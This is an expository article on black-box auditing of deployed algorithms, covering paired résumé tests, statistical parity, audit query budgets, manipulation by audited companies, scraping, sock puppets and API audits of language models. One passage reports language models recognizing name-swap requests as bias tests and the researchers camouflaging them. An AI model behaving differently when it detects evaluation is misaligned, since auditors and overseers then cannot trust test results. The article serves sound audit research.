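# Black-box auditing of deployed algorithms, and the limits of source-code disclosure

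## What a black-box audit is and where the method came from

A black-box audit tests a computer system using only its inputs and outputs. The auditor chooses the inputs, records the outputs and infers from the pattern how the system works. Outsiders use the method to learn how a company's software sets prices, ranks job applicants or selects what people see online, usually because they have no other way to find out.

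*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple audit of car insurance prices in Italy. Over two weeks in January 2024, the researchers sent 7,680 queries to a popular price-comparison website on behalf of invented drivers, then compared drivers who differed in a single answer on the form. When only the birthplace differed, the cheapest quote was a median of €125 higher for the driver born in Morocco than for the driver born in Milan. Prices might drift for reasons unconnected with the driver, so the researchers also submitted identical forms twice. Those repeat quotes agreed to within €5 in 98% of cases, compared with 0% for the Morocco and Milan quotes. Gender, which European law bars insurers from using to set rates, made no difference at the median.

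The birthplace effect was reversed in some pairs, though. In about one pair in twenty, the driver born in Morocco got a price at least €255 lower. Someone who tested only one pair might have concluded the opposite of the truth, so an audit needs many queries. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as querying an algorithm repeatedly and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and its possible effects on the world.

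The Italian quotes show that birthplace affects the price, but not where the effect arises. It could come from the six insurers that sold policies through the site or from the site itself.

### What "the algorithm" can mean

People who ask to see "the algorithm" may mean different things. In a tool that screens résumés for an employer, for example, the source code is the instructions programmers wrote to turn a résumé into numbers, run a calculation and output a score. The calculation depends on weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by programmers. The data includes both the past résumés and hiring decisions that shaped the weights and the file of the current applicant. The configuration consists of settings that the running system reads from outside its code, such as the score below which no recruiter sees an application. Finally, a recruiter looks at the list and phones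 some of the people on it, or ignores the scores. A rejection can result from any of these, and examining one may not reveal a fault in another.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies the kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can design inputs, send them and analyze the outputs. This shows the joint effect of all the parts up to the point where the auditor reads the result, but it doesn't isolate any of them. For example, the test includes the recruiter if the auditor mails an application to the employer and waits for a phone call, but not if the auditor reads the résumé tool's score.

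White-box access is the ability to inspect and manipulate a system's internals. For a neural network, that means seeing the weights and the intermediate values computed on the way to an answer, and being free to train the model further and see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built the system and how they use it, including documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. Only this kind of access can reveal the system's configuration and the staff's habits, and even then it may not. Casper and colleagues also describe grey-box access, a partial view of the internals. For instance, a company might let the auditor see the probabilities behind a language model's choice of words but not the weights that produced them.

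Researchers disagree about where source code belongs in this scheme. Casper and colleagues put it under outside-the-box access, along with documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of what evidence auditors need, counts it as part of white-box access, which also includes the weights and the training procedure but usually not the training data. A company that offers "white-box access" therefore commits to little unless it lists what the auditor will receive.

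The two papers also differ in emphasis about how much access an audit requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous audit. Both can be right, since the minimum may not be enough for a rigorous audit, but the choice has commercial consequences. Casper and colleagues point out that when Google lobbied the European Union over its AI law in 2021, it asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code. Google gave input and output testing as its example. Casper and colleagues call the assertion unsubstantiated.

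Programmers also distinguish static analysis, which examines a program without running it, from dynamic analysis, which examines it by running it. If an insurer handed over its pricing program, an auditor could do static analysis by searching the code for every line that reads the birthplace field, or dynamic analysis by running the program twice with different birthplaces and comparing the prices. Every black-box audit is dynamic, but a dynamic audit can also be white-box, because an auditor with access to a system's internals can watch them while it runs.

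### Testers, résumés and names

Black-box auditing descends from research on discrimination. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace it to the 1970s and the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, where government economists wanted to measure racial discrimination by landlords. In a paired test, two people of different races present themselves as otherwise similar home-seekers, ask about the same housing and record how the landlord treats each of them. However well they are trained, the two testers differ in more than their race, and if they know what the researchers are looking for, they may help to produce it.

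Applications on paper avoid much of this, because a researcher can copy a résumé exactly and change only the name. Social scientists call this design a correspondence audit. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites the best-known example, an experiment published in 2004 by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which résumés with distinctively white-sounding names drew substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with distinctively Black-sounding names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which together found racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring to be widespread and little changed over time. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, a gap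 too small for any single applicant, and probably any single recruiter, to notice.

Researchers who run audit studies lie to their subjects, do not ask for consent, and waste the time of landlords and employers, including honest ones. Sandvig and colleagues argue that scholars have tolerated these ethical problems because the evidence is so important and so hard to get otherwise. They also note that audit studies tend to be statistically simple, with coin-toss assignment and results given as percentages, because the studies often end up in court.

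### SABRE and the disclosure route

Airline booking produced an early example of a different approach, in which the law requires an algorithm's owner to disclose its rules. American Airlines launched its reservation system, SABRE, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were booking flights on most airlines through its terminals. American's employees learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it wasn't the best. They began to pick ranking criteria that favored American's flights, a practice known inside the company as "screen science".

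Other airlines with reservation systems did the same. The Seventh Circuit illustrated the practice with a hypothetical in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985). A customer wants to leave Denver for New York around noon. A rival airline has a flight at noon and United has one at 12:25, but United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to the rival's flight and so lists United's first. The screen still shows the true departure times, so an alert agent will not be fooled. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and a few such adjustments could push a competitor's flight onto a second screen that the agent might never open. Travel agencies with 43% of the industry's revenue used American's system, so a small change in the order of flights was worth millions of dollars.

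American did not deny it. According to Sandvig and colleagues, its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the "competitive raison d'etre" of the system. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, and the Justice Department had begun to investigate in 1982. The Board issued its final rule on July 27, 1984. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the rule took effect that November.

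The rule, as preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), barred a system from ranking flights by any factor directly or indirectly related to the airline's identity. It also required the system to give "any person upon request" its current criteria for ordering flights, the weight of each criterion and the specifications its programmers had used. Sandvig and colleagues date this disclosure duty to 1984. A "weight" in the rule is the importance someone assigned to a criterion such as total travel time, and is much easier to interpret than the learned weights of a neural network.

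The disclosure requirement lasted two decades. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) eliminated most of the rules immediately, and the disclosure requirement and the ban on biased displays both expired on July 31 of that year. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, a system may favor particular airlines if it displays a notice of this at the top of the results.

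Travel agents and competing airlines noticed the bias in SABRE by looking at its outputs. The first result was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. People often cite SABRE as an argument for opening up algorithms, and it is a good precedent for compelled disclosure, but disclosure was not how the bias came to light.

### From landlords to platforms

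Sandvig and colleagues began with SABRE when they proposed, in 2014, that researchers should audit internet platforms much as their predecessors had audited landlords. They did not expect the method to carry over unchanged. A housing study estimated how common discrimination was among thousands of landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. An audit of a search engine concerns one company, which may hold nearly the whole market and can afford to fight back. In that respect it resembles investigative reporting more than a survey. They set out five designs:

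1. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm itself and study it, as the SABRE rule allowed.
2. In a noninvasive user audit, researchers survey ordinary users about what a platform showed them, or collect the users' searches and results with their agreement.
3. In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated requests to a platform and stores the answers, sometimes through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another.
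4. In a sock puppet audit, programs impersonate users through artificial accounts whose traits the researchers control.
5. In a crowdsourced audit, human testers, paid or volunteer, use the platform as the researchers direct and hand over what they see.

Of the five audit designs, only the code audit involves examining the inside of the system. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would settle many questions, and they considered crowdsourcing the most promising design.

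A recent crowdsourced audit partly supports them. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), three American consumer and advocacy groups had 437 shoppers in four cities add the same groceries to their carts on the delivery service Instacart at the same moment, without buying them. Almost three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and a dozen eggs from one Washington store appeared at five. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart then ended the price tests and said it had assigned the prices at random, without using shoppers' personal data. A spread of prices is consistent with both random assignment and personalized pricing. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to know which shoppers saw which price and whether any of the shoppers' characteristics predict the price they saw.

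Language models have made the old résumé test very cheap to run. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, adding different signals of gender and ethnicity but keeping the work history the same, and planned almost 1.5 million requests to five models. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by between 1% and 3%. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models what salary a candidate should aim for, changing only the first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for the men, by $1,594 to $15,915. Both experiments were large and careful, but they tested models rather than an employer's hiring system, which has its own thresholds and recruiters and could show a larger or smaller gap.

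### Who carries out audits

Much of the published work comes from academic researchers. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing systems, of which 25 dealt with search engines and 12 with advertising. He noted that code audits remained under-explored, even though the code of a growing number of influential algorithms was public.

Journalists work faster and usually with fewer cases. In April 2020 the organization AlgorithmWatch gave Google's image-labeling service a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, and the service labeled it "gun". With a salmon-colored overlay on the hand, the service labeled the same picture "monocular". Kayser-Bril recounts in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that the "gun" label had disappeared within three days. Google apologized for the result but said it had found no evidence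 of systemic bias related to skin tone. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tested several more images and thought the example might be an error with no statistical bias behind it. The two pictures were enough to get the service changed, but they could not establish a pattern.

Unlike either group, regulators can compel answers, as the American authorities did with the airlines. They can also require others to do the testing. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and such rules create work for firms that audit for a fee. These firms, and the research groups that AI developers invite in, see only what the client agrees to show them. Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024 and found that, as far as public information showed, voluntary outside audits of the most advanced AI models had relied mainly on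 black-box access.

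## Designing test inputs and drawing conclusions from outputs

### Setting up a paired test

An audit starts with a question that an auditor could answer either way from the outputs. "Is this résumé tool biased?" is too vague, because an auditor could read almost any result as a yes. A testable question is whether the tool accepts applications less often when the auditor changes only the name, from one that sounds white to one that sounds Black. The null hypothesis is that the name makes no difference, and the auditor looks for evidence against it.

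The auditor then chooses the population of inputs, meaning the set of cases the conclusion will cover. A tool might treat names equally in applications for nursing jobs but not for warehouse jobs, and an auditor who tests only nursing applications would miss the difference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of language models as résumé screeners, starts from real job postings and creates four pairs of fictitious candidates for each one. The two candidates in a pair differ only in their names.

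The auditor draws names at random from lists used in earlier field experiments. A name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as their race, so a result from a single pair of names might reflect those instead. These differences tend to average out over many names, but not if the names for one race consistently suggest a different age or class from the names for the other. The auditor should also randomize anything else that could differ between the two versions, such as the order in which they are submitted. If the white-sounding name always went first and the tool became stricter during the day, the auditor would mistake that change for an effect of the name.

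Auditors can measure the noise in a system's outputs by submitting the same input more than once, as Rondina and colleagues did when they requested the same insurance quote twice. This check is even more necessary for language models. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 answers for each combination of prompt and settings it tested, and counted the unsafe ones. Unsafe answers still made up about 5.5% of the total at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to make a model always choose its most probable next word. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to the same prompt next time.

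Finally, the auditor should fix the analysis before seeing any results, including which comparisons to make, how many pairs to test and how to treat requests that return an error. An auditor who makes 36 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 36, which means requiring much stronger evidence from each comparison.

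*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested language models on hiring, lending and medical triage by changing only the applicants' names. They published their plan in advance, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them affected the results about as much as the demographic signals did. An auditor who chose the format after seeing the results could therefore have picked whichever gave the more striking one.

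### One thousand pairs

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 applications to a résumé tool, each in two versions. Version A has a white-sounding name and version B a Black-sounding one. The results are:

| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepted** | 300 | 60 |
| **A rejected** | 30 | 610 |

The tool accepted 36% of the A versions and 33% of the B versions, a gap of 3 percentage points. In 910 of the 1,000 pairs it accepted both versions or rejected both, so only the other 90 pairs can show which name it favors. If the name made no difference, the auditor would expect the tool to accept only the A version in about 45 of those 90 pairs. It did so in 60, and accepted only the B version in 30.

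McNemar's test measures how surprising the split is. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

The statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time and reach 10 about 0.2% of the time, so the auditor can reject the null hypothesis with some confidence. The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 percentage points.

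Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it removes the differences between applications, which cause most of the variation in outcomes. If the auditor had sent the A and B versions as two unrelated batches of 1,000, with the same acceptance rates, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance about one time in six.

The result shows that, for applications like these, changing the name changes the tool's decisions, more often to the disadvantage of the Black-sounding name. It doesn't show whether the tool learned the pattern from past hiring decisions, reacts to how common a name is, or does so for some other reason. The result also doesn't show how the employer's recruiters treat the scores, or that anyone intended the effect.

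The result also doesn't identify the victims. Suppose the auditor also sends 1,000 unchanged applications twice and gets different decisions in 70 cases. Most of the 90 split pairs could then be noise. Such noise affects both sides equally, so it is a poor explanation for the 60 to 30 imbalance, but the auditor can't conclude that any particular one of the 60 applicants lost the job because of the name.

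The tool could still have been biased if the pairs had split evenly. With 45 pairs on each side, McNemar's statistic would be zero even if the tool favored white-sounding names for office jobs and Black-sounding names for warehouse jobs. The auditor can check for this by analyzing the jobs separately, ideally as part of the original plan. McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Four pairs built for the same job posting, as in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, may have correlated results, and treating them as independent can overstate the evidence.

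### Disparities that arise through proxies

A paired test measures the effect of the feature that the auditor changes. A system can treat two groups very differently without using group membership if it uses a proxy, an input that stands in for another trait. Language skill can be a proxy for ethnicity. This issue arose when investigators measured group disparities in a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam.

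A résumé tool might ignore names and accept 50% of applicants who are fluent in the local language and 20% of those who aren't. If 80% of applicants in group 1 are fluent and 40% in group 2, the tool accepts 44% of group 1 and 32% of group 2. A paired test that changed only the name would find no effect, even though the groups' acceptance rates differ by 12 percentage points.

To detect it, the auditor compares the groups as they really are. The usual standard is statistical parity, also called demographic parity, which limits the difference between the groups' acceptance rates:

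Statistical parity: |P(accepted | group 1) − P(accepted | group 2)| ≤ η

P stands for probability, the vertical bar inside the brackets means "given", and η is the largest gap that the auditor will tolerate. With η at 5 points, the tool fails. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some characteristic L that might justify a difference:

Conditional parity: |P(accepted | group 1, L = l) − P(accepted | group 2, L = l)| ≤ η, for every value l

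If L is fluency, the tool passes with a gap of zero, because it treats equally fluent applicants alike whatever their group. Whether that makes the tool acceptable depends on the job. Fluency is a reasonable requirement for a court interpreter, but much less so for a night-shift shelf stacker. Statistics cannot determine which characteristics belong in L, and a company that can choose them freely can explain away almost any disparity.

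Statistical parity also needs information that a paired test doesn't. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that the formula assumes access to the distribution of inputs, which here means knowing who actually applies. The same tool would show no gap in a town where the two groups were equally fluent. Some other fairness measures compare error rates, such as the share of good candidates the tool rejects. The auditor then has to know which candidates were good, and employers seldom learn how the people they turned away would have done.

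Proxies for demographic identity are hard to remove from text. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, earlier research found that language models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that the prose of résumés revealed applicants' demographic identity even without identifying details. An audit that changes only the name leaves the dialect and prose unchanged, so it may understate how differently a system treats real members of different groups.

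### From a legal rule to a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, propose using hypothesis testing to translate legal requirements into audits. They express a requirement as a function g of the algorithm f, and call the algorithm compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. For statistical parity, g is the absolute gap between two groups' acceptance rates, minus the allowed gap η. The same form can cover other rules, such as a cap on the worst harm a system may do to anyone in a given population.

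The auditor's null hypothesis works like a legal presumption. If the null hypothesis is that the system complies, the auditor must find enough evidence to reject it, and the company has little reason to help. If it is that the system doesn't comply, the company carries the burden of proof and has a strong reason to hand over evidence.

Whether an auditor presumes compliance or non-compliance can decide the result. Suppose a rule allowed a gap of up to 4 percentage points between the two versions in the 1,000-pair test. The measured gap was 3 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to about 5. Because the data don't establish whether the true gap is above or below 4 points, the tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance.

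Cen and Alur break the test into four parts. The evidence is the set of inputs and outputs. The statistical model is a set of assumptions about how the evidence arose, such as that the inputs are independent draws from a known population. The tolerance is how often the auditor is willing to flag a compliant system, and the decision rule specifies which evidence counts as a violation. A good rule detects as many noncompliant systems as possible within the tolerance.

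Small audits detect few small gaps. In a system where the two members of a pair get different results 9% of the time, an auditor needs about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, and about 7,000 for a 1-point gap. If a company is presumed compliant until an audit shows otherwise, it benefits from anything that limits the number of queries. The tolerance also has to account for multiple tests, including repeated audits of a system that changes.

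Legislators often leave these choices open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by the same two authors, examines the rules for New York City's hiring-tool audits. The rules require auditors to use historical data and permit test data, such as synthetic applications, only where there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. They don't define that term or explain how to construct the test data. They forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, so an employer that never asked for this information may have thousands of records that the auditor can't use. They also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

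The New York rules require impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. American employment regulators have long used 80% as a benchmark for this ratio, the "four-fifths rule". The tool in the 1,000-pair test would pass with a ratio of 92%, even though it reacts to names. The tool that ignores names but favors fluent applicants has a ratio of 73% and would fail. An auditor needs both the ratio and the paired test to detect the first tool's reaction to names and the second tool's unequal selection rates.

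### What a clean result leaves open

Some audits look for failures that should never happen, such as a chatbot giving instructions for making a weapon. Suppose the auditor sends n independent queries and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of approximately 3/n.

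After 3,000 queries without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A system that answers a million requests a day could therefore still fail up to 1,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million queries without a failure.

The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the auditor tests only polite questions in English, the bound doesn't cover rude questions or other languages. Even a well-drawn sample can miss rare triggers. If a system misbehaves only when a request contains a particular phrase, and one request in a million contains it, 3,000 random requests have about a 0.3% chance of including the phrase. The audit would probably miss the problem, even though its estimate of the average failure rate would be accurate.

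When outputs vary randomly, an audit can miss a failure even if it tests the right prompt. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 5.5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of producing none in 20 trials. Repeating the prompt reduces uncertainty about its failure rate, but the repeats don't count as tests of other prompts.

An auditor can instead look for failures by choosing the inputs most likely to cause them, which is called red teaming. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from auditing, which it defines as estimating a specified property of a system. Red teaming can find failures that random sampling misses, but an auditor can't use the number found to estimate how often users will encounter them.

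### Choosing queries on a budget

Queries cost money, and platforms may block anyone who sends too many. Precise estimates from random sampling require many queries, because halving the error takes four times as many. With acceptance rates near 50%, measuring a gap between two groups to within 2 percentage points takes about 9,600 queries, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 38,000.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask whether an auditor could do better by choosing each query based on the previous answers. They assume that the auditor knows the distribution of inputs and the model class, the family of models that includes the company's model. At each step the auditor considers every model in the class that agrees with the answers so far. These candidates differ in their disparity, so the auditor picks a query whose answer will narrow the range of disparities,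 and stops when all the remaining candidates have nearly the same disparity.

For some classes of model, this greatly reduces the number of queries. A linear model adds up weighted features and accepts anyone whose total passes a cutoff. The auditor can vary one feature at a time to find the value at which the decision flips, then calculate the disparity from those values. If the features follow bell curves, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and hardly at all with the precision required. Random sampling needs fewer queries when there are very many features and the required precision is modest. In general, even approximating the best fixed procedure closely is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang also designed a practical substitute that uses somewhat more queries.

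Yan and Zhang also wanted to protect against cheating. A company might pass the audit and then switch to a more profitable model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries but answers other queries differently. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would remain accurate after any such switch. Random sampling can estimate the current disparity very accurately, but it isn't manipulation-proof.

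Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that for sufficiently expressive models, no strategy protects better against manipulation than random sampling with the right number of queries from each group. If a model can give any combination of answers, its answer about one applicant doesn't help predict its answer about another, so choosing applicants carefully has no advantage. The protection depends only on the share of each group that the auditor has tested. If an auditor has tested 10% of all possible applicants in each group and found no gap, the company's next model could still favor either group by as much as 90 percentage points while matching every recorded answer.

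The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model makes yes-or-no decisions about a finite set of possible inputs, and the auditor knows which of two groups each input belongs to.
- The model class can fit any pattern of answers, or the auditor doesn't know the class, which has the same effect. A weaker version covers models that can memorize any answers up to some number of cases while remaining accurate on the rest.
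- The company answers honestly during the audit and must give the same answers if the auditor repeats the queries. A provider that alters its answers for auditors breaks this assumption.
- The auditor wants a guarantee against the worst model that the company could adopt later.

The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. The theorem doesn't rule out better ways of measuring the current model's disparity.

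It is less clear how closely real systems resemble the worst case. Godinot and colleagues audited 10% of the records in each of three datasets. On the larger datasets, simple models such as linear classifiers left a company little room to cheat. More flexible models left more room, and on two of the datasets it reached almost the theoretical maximum. Yan and Zhang's practical method may not help much even where the theorem leaves room for improvement. *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing*, by Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, tested the method on records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and found it never substantially better than random sampling. When the researchers let the model change a few of its audited answers, as a model might after routine retraining, their variant of the method saved up to two thirds of the queries for decision trees but none for linear models.

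*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much cheating an audit of a given size must leave possible. The bound is (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions the company could flip to widen the gap between the two groups, B is the number the auditor can check and s is the size of the larger group. With 10,000 applicants in two equal groups and half of each accepted, the company could widen the gap by accepting the 2,500 rejected members of one group and rejecting the 2,500 accepted members of the other, so N is 5,000. Even if an auditor checked 1,000 of those people, the company could still create a gap of 80 percentage points.

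Such a company would accept and reject people almost entirely by group, which would hurt its business and be easy for others to notice. When Verma and colleagues tried the switch with real logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap widened by less than the bound. Auditors who concentrated on borderline cases also limited the damage better than those who sampled at random. They could do this because real models can't produce every pattern of answers.

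Choosing each query based on earlier answers can greatly reduce the number needed to measure a model as it stands. Hartmann and colleagues use this approach to measure disparity, defined as how much better a system ranks cases for one group than for another. They train two small stand-in models that both approximately match the answers received so far, one with the largest disparity they can find and the other with the smallest. They then query the cases on which the two disagree most. On a hate-speech detector in which they had planted a disparity, they needed 144 queries to reduce the average error to 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. For GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that they asked to guess people's occupations from their biographies, the same error required 340 queries instead of 1,748. When they accepted an error of 0.05 on the biographies, the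 difference was much smaller, at 148 queries compared with 212. The method requires correct labels for every case and offers no guarantee about later versions of the model.

Efficient queries can also worry the model's owner, because the answers an auditor needs to predict the disparity may be enough to copy the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that learns only how the model's outputs compare across groups and finds the largest gap between any two of them. Ajarra and Basu prove that the number of queries depends on how complicated those comparisons can be, which settles a question that Yan and Zhang had left open. In their experiments, the estimates were accurate while several different models still fitted the answers. A version of the method still works if the owner falsifies some responses, as long as each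 response is more likely to be true than false.

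## Probing a live system

Auditors who test a live system study the one that real users use, but they give up a lot of control. The owner can change the system during the test or block the auditor, and other users can affect its outputs. How much control auditors keep depends on whether they use an API, scrape web pages, run sock puppets or recruit real users.

### API queries

An auditor who uses an API writes a program that sends structured requests and stores the answers. The auditor controls the full text of each request and can send thousands cheaply. But the system's owner decides which requests the API accepts and can withdraw the API altogether. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that audits of YouTube's recommendations multiplied mainly because YouTube's API made them possible, and that it no longer does.

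*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 language models through APIs, using pairs of fictitious candidates, one with a white-sounding name and one with a Black-sounding name. Each request included a job posting and one candidate, and instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. Every model evaluated 24,024 pairs.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted the white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white-sounding names. Nine favored Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those gaps lost significance after correction for the number of models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favored women. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their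 only older model is GPT-3.5-turbo. They report no replies from the companies.

The researchers reached the models through cloud services and wrote their own prompt, so, like Keita and colleagues, they tested models rather than an employer's hiring system. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software almost all Fortune 500 companies use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The audit did not test Workday's software, so it provides little evidence about whether those claims are true. Audits that reach a chatbot through its API have the same problem, because the app that people use may include hidden instructions, web search, a memory of earlier conversations and safety filters that the API lacks.

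Test requests can also be easy to recognize. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests for their name-swapping study. Some requests asked a model to rank four candidates whose applications differed only in the names. When the researchers asked what these requests were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked the four candidates equal every time.

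The models also ranked candidates equal whenever the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties don't show that the models noticed the test and hid their preferences, or that they had none. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore camouflaged the comparison by giving the four candidates applications of different quality and rotating the names among them, so that no single request looked like a test. The models then described only 2% of the requests as tests. When the question was multiple-choice, however, they chose the fairness test for 70% of the camouflaged requests and for 74% of similar requests with no racial contrast, so the question probably prompted that answer.

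### Scraping

If no suitable API exists, an auditor can use a script to load and save the pages an ordinary visitor would see. The auditor controls the search terms, the timing and, to some extent, the browser and location. The saved pages can include material an API would omit, such as advertisements.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) warns that even a small change to a website's layout can stop a scraper from working. A scraper that keeps running but records the wrong part of the page is worse, so a careful auditor saves the original pages and checks some by hand. Websites may also block a visitor who loads pages too quickly, or show different results to visitors with a browsing history.

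Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, ran a founding study of this kind. She had never been arrested, but a search for her name had produced an ad asking whether she had. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names are given mainly to Black babies or mainly to white babies. She searched for the names on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried Google ads, and recorded the ads that appeared.

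Many of the ads came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records. On the Reuters site, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the company's 488 ads for Black-identifying names and 48% of its 638 ads for white-identifying names. An ad for a Black-identifying name was therefore 25% more likely to suggest an arrest, whether or not the person had a record.

Instant Checkmate and Google both denied racial profiling. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it gave Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. Google's system learned which version of an ad attracted the most clicks and displayed that version more often. If people clicked on "arrest" more often after searching for Black-identifying names, the disparity could have arisen without anyone choosing it. Sweeney couldn't tell from her data whether that had happened.

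### Sock puppets

Auditors can use a fake user, called a sock puppet, to control the user information a system receives. Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta built AdFisher to run controlled experiments with artificial browser profiles. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), they started 1,000 fresh browsers and randomly set the gender on Google's ad settings page to male for half of them and female for the rest. All the browsers visited the same employment websites, then loaded a news site and recorded its ads.

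Google showed the male profiles an ad for a coaching service 1,852 times and showed it to the female profiles 318 times. The service promised executive jobs paying over $200,000. Browsers running at the same time can affect one another, for example by using up an advertiser's budget, so the researchers chose a statistical test that did not assume the browsers were independent. The random assignment showed that the gender setting caused the difference. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the coaching service or competition from other advertisers was responsible. Google replied that advertisers can choose the audience they want to reach.

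A profile on a social media platform takes more work to build, because the platform infers interests from behavior. The auditor has to script what the account will do, including which videos it watches and skips. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, calls this combination of a user profile and a sequence of actions an audit scenario.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, studied whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic they no longer want to see. TikTok's home screen, the "For You" feed, shows videos that an algorithm selects for each user. Earlier audits mostly used TikTok's website, even though the site lacked many of the app's features and about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. Kaplan and colleagues instead ran the app on simulated Android phones.

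The researchers created six new accounts for each run. To prevent anything from carrying over, they reset each phone's advertising ID and the app's stored data. They also skipped the app's question about interests and denied the app access to contacts. They then trained an account by searching for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watching the first 25 results. Next, they scrolled through 200 videos in the account's feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds.

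ChatGPT decided which videos were on topic from their descriptions and hashtags. It agreed with human raters about 95% of the time but missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking counts are probably too low. Even so, the account trained on cooking received 89 cooking videos out of 200, compared with 17 for an untrained account. The counts were 89 and 3 for sports betting, and 76 and 3 for fitness.

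Two accounts trained separately will have seen different videos, so a later difference between them might come from their histories. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages the TikTok app sends to report what a user has watched, then sent equivalent messages for new accounts, so TikTok's servers registered the same history for each.

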